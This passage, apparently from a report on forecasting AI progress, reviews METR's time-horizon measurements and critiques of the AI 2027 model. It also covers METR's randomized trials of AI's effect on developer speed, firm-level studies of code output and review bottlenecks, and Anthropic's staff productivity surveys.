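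Lifland replied for Kokotajlo and himself. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and promised corrections. They also dropped one argument for shrinkage, about the delay between training a model and releasing it, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They still defended their model as the least bad available, arguing that there are no data for much of what matters, so a forecaster has to estimate it or leave it out. They thought the case for shrinkage was strongest at very long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the Superhuman Coder, with a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. Without built-in shrinkage, that chance fell substantially but stayed above 10%.

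That is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but making it means conceding titotal's most important point, that METR's data did not determine the curve. The 2027 date was an informed opinion that the authors had checked against a model, and readers who took it for an extrapolation of a measured trend trusted it too much. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model.

### The graph and its two scores

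Many readers knew the forecast from a graph in a note to AI 2027, which showed the time horizon curving upward to a Superhuman Coder in early 2027. The graph plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when the correct figure was 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its caption had each doubling taking 15% less time than the last, but the model used 10%. More seriously, the authors had drawn the curve to give a rough sense of the forecast rather than generating it from the model. Kokotajlo and Alexander still posted versions of it with new AI models added, and Kokotajlo described one result as consistent with the prediction, though he called this weak evidence.

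After titotal raised the problem, Lifland plotted simulation runs that did reach a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored progress in 2025 at 1.04x against a central run of that kind, while the same measurements scored 0.66x against the published curve.

The displayed curve climbed much earlier. A reader of tdo's post estimated that it reached about four hours at the end of 2025, at 80% success. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August, so keeping up with the curve would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. The same results were on schedule against the central run, so that run must have been lower at the end of 2025 and caught up later.

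The 1.04x figure is a better test of the model than the 0.66x figure, which better tests what the public saw. Neither figure is much evidence about 2027, because two curves can be far apart in 2025 and still reach the same point in the same month.

### Measurements since then

The trend sped up in 2025. In August, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was still slower than in the fast case he had thought possible, which was an eight-hour horizon by then.

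In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR had re-estimated mostly the same AI models, so the change of tasks was the main cause of these shorter doubling times. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In the table above, the drop from 165 days to 131 is nearly the whole difference between the middle row and the bottom row. A new selection of tasks could therefore move a forecast by a year or more.

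Like Kokotajlo, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new release, attributed much of the faster pace to reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. Commenters added that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, which might mean that noise had inflated the 50% figures.

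The next models were close to the limit of what METR could measure. In January Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

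The interval is so wide because the model succeeded at nearly everything. METR needs tasks that an AI fails about half the time to locate the 50% point. When few such tasks remain, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. *How to game the METR plot* had already argued that 14 prompts dominated the discussion of AI in 2025, and that a company could train for them, even by accident, because their topics were public.

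On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, again with a wide interval. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The result showed that Mythos Preview was very capable, but its time horizon could have been 16 hours or several times that.

In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tried to raise the test's ceiling with a new suite that includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. On those figures, the predicted slowdown had not happened.

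For longer tasks, METR has to estimate more of the human times instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in those times matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring for dating a milestone, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings and would shift the date by about five months at the recent pace, whereas an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling still to come. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

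Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 50% horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of that rise may have required little improvement in the models. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found a nearly straight relationship, with no sign that longer tasks get progressively easier. AI 2027's argument was mostly about tasks of weeks and years, which these data do not cover.

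### What the curve means inside a lab

The curve is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at programming tasks that a computer can check, and it is the longest consistent record of this improvement. However, the people METR timed did not know the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of that employee's work. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

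Research involves plenty of work of that kind, and the November update included some of it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The AI models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of METR's job, and it is close to what a lab's researchers do when they choose an experiment.

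The size of the gap inside the companies is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data published by OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models of September, Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 27 hours on METR's scale and 12 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks. Naam derived the 27 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from a METR measurement, and some of the real requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete. These problems could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

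A constant thirty-threefold gap would only delay the forecast by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied. If that continues, the curve overstates how fast AI is improving at real research work, as well as how capable it already is.

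## The 2025 randomized trial that found developers slowed by AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial on real programming work and found that AI slowed developers down, as Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). A programmer might have expected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to save time on jobs that take about an hour, since its 50% time horizon was about that long. METR ran the trial partly to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research. It is the first independent randomized trial among the works covered in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI.

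### How the trial worked

Earlier experiments had mostly found large productivity gains from AI. In one of them, developers with AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster, but the exercise was small, self-contained and probably similar to much of the AI's training data. Other studies used real work but measured output by counts such as lines of code. Becker and colleagues wanted to test real tasks that developers had defined before anyone knew whether AI would be available for them.

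METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old.

Each developer listed jobs that the project needed anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use generative AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. After some basic training from METR, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

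The developers worked on the tasks in any order and recorded their screens. They submitted the code to their projects, where another developer usually reviewed it. They reported how long they had worked before the review and how long they spent on corrections afterwards. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each took two hours on average.

### The result and its calculation

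Tasks unexpectedly took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They gave the forecasters a detailed description of the trial and offered them money for accurate predictions. The table converts the answers into coding uplift, which is one divided by the relative time, though the conversion is approximate for averages.

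| | Change in time with AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% longer (2% to 39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |

A plain comparison of the average times gives a bigger slowdown of 34%. The published figure comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of the tasks:

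log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not influence the forecasts. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

In an invented example, two tasks done without AI had forecasts of 50 and 100 minutes and took exactly that long. Two tasks done with AI had forecasts of 60 and 120 minutes and took 72 and 144. The tasks done with AI took 44% longer on average (108 minutes versus 75), but their forecasts were also 20% longer. The regression accounts for the forecasts, so it attributes to AI only the 20% by which each of those tasks exceeded its forecast, which corresponds to a β of about 0.18.

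Similarly, in the trial, the tasks with AI happened to have a longer average forecast, 116 minutes against 106 for the others. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of those forecasts leaves a slowdown of about 22%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less weight. Logarithms also treat speedups and slowdowns evenly. If one task takes twice as long with AI and another half as long, the two cancel out, while a plain average of 2 and 0.5 would show a 25% slowdown.

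The interval implies a β of about 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.08, so the effect is a little over two standard errors from zero. This is decent but far from overwhelming evidence of a slowdown. Four other ways of calculating the effect gave similar results.

### Felt speed and measured speed

METR considered leaving the slowdown out of its headline because it thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was the more robust conclusion and likely to hold in more settings. But it decided the slowdown was a real measurement that readers should hear about.

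If we treat the developers' average estimate as exact, a true time saving of 20% would be about five standard errors from the measured result. The developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but the measured figure was 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They gave their second estimate after many hours of using the tools, and it was barely lower than the first.

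The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted gains of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted gain shrank. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. If the same is true elsewhere, a staff survey may help identify which kinds of work benefit most from AI without reliably measuring how much anyone has gained.

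Work may feel faster when it takes less effort. Some developers reported that tasks took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubted that the only reason was a mistaken belief that it made them faster. Developers may reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring, but a company that wants to know when its research will be finished still needs to measure how long the work takes.

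### Why the developers slowed down

The slowdown is surprising because developers could always choose not to use AI. If they had used it only where it saved time, being allowed to use it could not have made them slower. Overconfidence in AI is therefore part of the explanation. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors and thought five were likely to have contributed, including overconfidence. The other four were the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of the maintainers' unwritten knowledge.

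AI slowed developers down more on tasks that they had rated beforehand as familiar, and on those they had rated as needing little outside reference material. One developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at using an unfamiliar tool. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, thought an agent had no chance of doing better. The comparisons based on ratings divide an already small sample, and the paper warns against relying on any one of them.

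Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and wrote the solution by hand.

To see where the time went, METR had people label screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings and cases of cheating, it had 74 tasks and 84 hours of video. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%.

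Those shares are large enough to matter. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, checking and waiting take up about 15 of the 119 minutes, leaving 104 for everything else, including writing prompts. If the recordings are representative, AI removed very little of the ordinary work. However, the labellers labelled the shorter recordings first, so the shares may differ for long tasks.

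METR's follow-up, *Research Update* (2025), gives a better idea of what the developers had to check. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects by itself. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, which is close to what its time horizon would predict for tasks that took people 1.3 hours on average. But when METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, none was good enough to merge without changes. Even the ones that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had problems with documentation or formatting.

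This helps to reconcile the trial with the time horizon curve, since an automatic test does not check for most of what a maintainer would reject, but it does not fully explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Both are well below 1.3 hours, so developers who started from such drafts should have saved time. The estimates may be too low. METR called them very rough, and the reviewers, unlike the developers in the trial, had the finished human version beside them. The developers also had to write prompts, read the drafts and abandon some of them, none of which counts as repair time.

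Becker and colleagues could not determine whether ten other factors contributed to the slowdown. For example, developers may have done more than the task required when they had AI, which would account for some of the extra time. They wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour a task was forecast to take, but the difference was not statistically significant, and AI code can be longer without doing more. Developers who said their tasks had grown were also slowed down less than the others.

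The researchers found evidence against six more possible explanations for the slowdown. Developers used AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed. They did not use it in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, too few to hide a large benefit. Developers who finished all their tasks were still slowed by 21%, so unfinished tasks did not cause the result. For tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the times developers reported, so the result did not depend on their memory of their hours.

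### Objections

The trial had only sixteen developers, but each worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between them largely cancel out. AI slowed down three quarters of them, which makes it unlikely that one or two unusual people produced the result. But tasks by the same person are not fully independent. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the developers and then their tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. With a lower end of only 2%, it doesn't have to widen much to include zero. The small sample is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the slowdown and some reason to doubt that there was one, but a much weaker reason to think that AI gave the developers the 20% speedup they reported.

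The most popular objection is that the developers didn't know how to use Cursor, the AI tool in the trial. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that the trial had mostly measured people at the start of a steep learning curve. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, which supports this view.

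Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience than these developers. The outside forecasters had also known about the developers' experience and still predicted a large speed-up. The proposed remedy has a problem too, because people who have worked with AI for years may have become worse at working without it. A trial would then show a large benefit even if the AI had not improved.

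The data give the objection little support. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The case of the experienced developer also weakened after publication, when a second participant told METR of an error in the survey and reported more than 100 hours of earlier experience. AI had slowed this person down, and including their tasks reduced the experienced group's gain from about 25% to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the matter. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test.

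The objection about the projects most limits what the trial can show, and Becker and colleagues largely agree with it. Old projects with millions of users tend to have strict rules on testing, style and documentation, and their maintainers know the code extremely well. AI has less to offer there than in a new project or to someone new to the code. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with large gains in both cases. So the trial can't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, and the paper doesn't claim that it did.

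Paying developers by the hour may also be a problem, since nobody lost money by working slowly. The rate was the same with and without AI, so it could distort the comparison only if AI made it easier to dawdle. The recordings show somewhat more idle time with AI, so this remains possible. Paying a bonus for each finished task instead would have given developers a reason to split up their tasks or lower their standards.

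Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so the order was not randomized. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh, AI would look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues had no reports of this but could not rule it out. The tasks may also have affected one another, because what a developer learns about the code in one task can shorten the next. Some of the benefit or harm from AI could therefore have carried over to tasks done without it.

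Finally, developers reluctant to work without AI may have declined to join, creating a selection effect. Becker and colleagues heard no objections during recruitment to doing half the work without AI, but one participant said afterwards that this requirement would make them unlikely to join again. In the repeat trial that began in August 2025, the effect became so strong that METR (2026) called the new data unreliable.

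### What the trial meant for forecasts

None of the tasks came from inside an AI company. Like the trial's developers, many lab staff are experts who know their own code. But they also write a lot of experimental code that they run a few times and throw away, and it doesn't need the documentation of a public library. They may also get new models before anyone else. Coding uplift at the labs in early 2025 could easily have been higher than 0.84x, but the trial can't show by how much.

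The trial still mattered to the forecasts because there was so little other evidence. The model behind AI 2027 started with AI already speeding up research by about 1.1x. With Redwood Research's exponent and the bottleneck formula, and coding again at 40% of the work, that requires a labour uplift of about 1.19x and a coding uplift of about 1.7x. The outside experts had predicted nearly as large a coding uplift for METR's developers, but AI slowed them down. The 1.1x starting value had looked cautious, but it assumed that lab staff gained far more from AI than METR's developers, the only people anyone had properly measured.

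Kokotajlo said at the time that the result had lengthened his timelines somewhat. In December the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The trial was one reason to lower them, but it doesn't explain the whole delay, because the model had changed in other ways too.

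The developers' misjudgement of their own speed also casts doubt on Anthropic's surveys of its staff, which rely on the same kind of self-assessment. If lab employees overestimated their speed by as much as METR's developers did, a reported uplift of 1.5x would mean no gain. But there is no good reason to apply that factor as a standard correction, because it comes from 16 people and one generation of tools. The error may also shrink when the gains are large enough to be obvious, since someone who finishes a week's work in a day is unlikely to be wrong about having saved time. It matters most for reports of modest gains, which were typical in 2025.

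The 19% slowdown figure is out of date. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out, and they worked on one task at a time with an AI that needed frequent supervision. They also used far less computing power per request than later agents do. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to speed up developers even in these projects, and thought this might happen soon. By late 2026, agents could finish tasks that take a person days, so a figure from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be used to estimate their effect. It is now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring how much coding uplift has risen since early 2025.

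## The repeat trial and what broke it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. When it published the results in February 2026, it warned readers not to rely on them. A growing number of developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, which had distorted the data.

METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer or less mature. Pay fell from $150 an hour to $50, and the procedure was otherwise the same.

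### Reading the numbers

METR reports the effect of AI as a change in the time a task takes, so "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks took 18% less time with AI. That is a coding uplift of 1 / 0.82, or about 1.22x.

| | Change in time with AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
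| New recruits | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both later intervals include zero effect. Some people still announced online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), an April blog post, tries to correct this misreading. The 18% comes from only ten people, and METR called the data very weak evidence about the size of any gain.

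The evidence that AI had become more useful is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it saved time. If these are 95% intervals, like those of the original trial, the returning developers' result is about 1.4 standard errors from zero but about 2.3 from the original slowdown. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, so the comparison with the original trial is not quite like for like.

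The new recruits' smaller gain is odd, since AI should help more with small, new projects than with the old ones in the first trial. But the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

### How selection spoiled the estimate

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Some developers declined to take part, so the trial was missing the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

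An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Two developers each have ten tasks that take four hours by hand. The first is an AI enthusiast who finishes each task in one hour with AI. The second finishes four tasks in 1.8 hours each with AI, but the other six still take 3.8 hours each. All 20 tasks would take 80 hours by hand and take 10 + 7.2 + 22.8 = 40 hours with AI, so the true uplift is 2x.

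The enthusiast then declines to join the trial, and the second developer holds back the four tasks that AI speeds up most.

| Work that remains | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 80 | 40 | 2x |
| After the enthusiast declines | 40 | 30 | 1.33x |
| After the other developer holds back four tasks | 24 | 22.8 | 1.05x |

The trial measures a time saving of 5%, close to the 4% that METR found for its new recruits. The random assignment is sound, but a larger trial with the same gaps would still give the wrong answer, with a smaller margin of error.

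Developers could also distort the result after the assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose the second developer in the example does three of the remaining six tasks by hand. One task proves difficult and takes six hours, while the other two take three hours each, so the average is still four. If the developer abandons the six-hour task, the average for finished work drops to three hours. Tasks done with AI average 3.8 hours, so AI now appears to make work 27% slower. METR's adjustment for the forecast length of each task would not fix this, because the developer had expected all three to take four hours.

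The example is extreme, because 70% of the work (in hours by hand) never reaches the trial. METR thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. If AI saved 4% of the time on the work in the trial, a true uplift of 2x would require at least 48% of all the work to be missing from the trial, even if AI did the missing part instantly. A true uplift of 1.3x would require only about 27% to be missing, if AI made that part four times as fast. An uplift of 2x is still possible, because a minority of tasks can contain most of the hours when developers hold back the longest ones, but it would require much heavier selection than METR described.

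METR considered its estimate a likely lower bound. That is probably right, but not every flaw in the trial lowers the estimate. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, and a task can take less time because the developer did less. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

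The refusals are only indirect evidence of a speed-up. METR attributed them mainly to higher expectations of AI, but thought the pay cut had contributed. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The complaint could be about lost time or about effort, and most developers in the original trial had kept using an AI tool even though AI had slowed them down.

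### Differences between developers and tasks

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's public data for signs of the large gains that selection might have removed. It pooled the two groups and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI. The time saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a second model, which allowed the effect to vary by developer, the largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%, or an uplift of 1.33x.

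TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the best cases in the data. This raised the overall saving to about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD presented the calculation as a rough exercise and did not estimate the uncertainty of any of these figures. It had also chosen the one-hour threshold partly because that threshold produced a larger difference.

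The adjustment depends almost entirely on what the missing tasks were like. Developers held them back because they expected unusually large gains from AI, so the best remaining cases may be a poor substitute. If half of the work was missing and AI did it ten times as fast, as in the case of the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks, the overall uplift would be about 1.9x. Reanalysis cannot determine whether 1.25x or 1.9x is right, because the necessary data do not exist.

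METR has considered several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. METR could also have each developer use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't withhold any, but the trial would lose the real work that made the original valuable.

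### What technical workers say

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The survey did not require anyone to give up AI. The median answer for speed was 3x. For value, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

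METR expected reallocation to inflate the speed gains people reported. In its example, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the academic can truthfully report a speed gain of 3.9x. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work was worth little more than a week's work without AI. METR was surprised that the gap between the reported gains in speed and value was not larger.

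METR thinks the value answers could be about right but has several reasons to suspect they are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had judged their own speed. METR also examined seven people who claimed value gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two of the three value questions should have produced nearly the same answers but did not.

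The change over time may be more informative than the level. On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. If people exaggerated by the same factor for 2025 and 2026, the ratio between those estimates is still accurate, and AI became about 1.5 times as helpful within a year. The returning developers' coding uplift rose by almost the same factor, from 0.84x to 1.22x. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the survey asked about value instead of time, and respondents had to remember how useful AI was a year earlier.

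### More code, less extra software

Using company records avoids the problems of refusals and self-assessment. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used records from 718 firms that track their engineers' work through the analytics company Jellyfish. The firms began using AI at different times, so the economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. In the August version of the study, which Ars Technica covered in October, coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) by 23%.

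Finished work did not increase nearly as much. Chen and Stratton counted completed projects and the tasks that firms marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use. Neither count rose by a statistically significant amount, and the data ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. A machine-learning estimate of how long each task would take an engineer showed no increase in task size, which would have made a simple count misleading.

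The study's explanation is that human review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code.

A revision from 14 November softens the main result. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the revision covers 655 firms and extends the data from March to August 2026. Pull requests rose by 35.7%. Resolved tasks rose by 13.7%, a result of borderline significance. This is above the August version's 12% ceiling, so "no more finished software" is no longer a fair summary, but it is still less than half the rise in pull requests. Developers waited 56% longer for approval, and bug reports did not change significantly.

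Firms can't easily speed up review by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and 341% if review speeds up as much as coding.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The engineers nearly reached the target after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching twice its pre-AI level after about nine months. This somewhat supports the objection that METR's first trial tested people too early in their learning, although the AI models were also improving during those months.

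The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. Engineers also knew that the company was counting pull requests, which gave them a reason to produce more. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Engineers didn't have to undo changes at a higher rate, so there was no obvious fall in quality. A company can therefore ease the review bottleneck by changing how it reviews code, but the amount of merged code doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

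The same narrowing appears among individual developers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Saved code changes rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means AI is a poor replacement for the remaining human steps. In the earlier example, coding is 40% of the work and becomes 4x faster. If the same elasticity held between coding and other work, the labour uplift would be about 1.5x, only slightly above the 1.4x for fixed proportions.

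### Uplift outside the labs in 2026

The revised Harvard figures make it possible to separate coding uplift from labour uplift at the same firms. Woodruff reports that lines of code rose by 44% while the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Engineers therefore produced about 1.9 times as much code per hour of coding (1.44 / 0.773). This ratio overstates coding uplift if AI writes longer code for the same function. Some of the labour freed from coding went into review, which grew by 43%, and finished work rose by only about 14%.

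A reasonable estimate of the coding uplift for professional developers in the first half of 2026 is 1.2x to 2x. The lower figure is close to the result for returning developers in METR's trial, which probably missed some of the largest gains. The upper figure is close to the gain in code per hour at the firms in the Harvard study. The gain in finished software was smaller, probably between 10% and 30%, and the evidence for the bottom of that range is only borderline. The survey's 3x figure for speed is not a good estimate of either gain, because it includes work that people would never have done by hand.

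These estimates may be too low for late 2026, since none of the data extend beyond August. The range for finished software may also be too low for an AI lab, because throwaway experimental code needs less review than a commercial product, so code written faster would be less likely to sit waiting for review.

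## Anthropic's staff surveys and code counts

Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times about how much AI helps them, and it counts the code they produce. Both figures are much higher than those from ordinary software firms. In spring 2026, its researchers typically reported producing four times as much as they would have without AI, and its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as before 2025.

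### The 2025 study

In August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among its best models, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff answered the question "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" by choosing a range, such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time. The highest option was anything over 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it. Someone who got three times as much done would have chosen the same option as someone who got ten times as much done. The average gain therefore depends on the number used for this group, and raising that number by 100 percentage points would raise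 the average by 14 percentage points.

About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels, and the rest were among 207 people whom the researchers had messaged directly. In both groups, people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The survey also asked for names, so employees were telling their employer how useful they found its own product. Anthropic acknowledged that this could have inflated the answers.

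Some of the gain came from extra work. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including data dashboards, small tools and long-postponed repairs, would not have been done without Claude. If they used Claude in 59% of their work, the extra tasks made up about 16% of the total. If their output really was 1.5 times what it would have been without Claude, then excluding the extra tasks it was about 1.26 times (1.5 × 0.84). The extra tasks were worth something, so the real gain in value would lie between those two figures.

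### Surveys of newer models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, also included a staff survey. Heavy users of Claude reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. In February 2026, 16 employees put their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 at between 1.3x and 8x, with a mean of about 2.5x.

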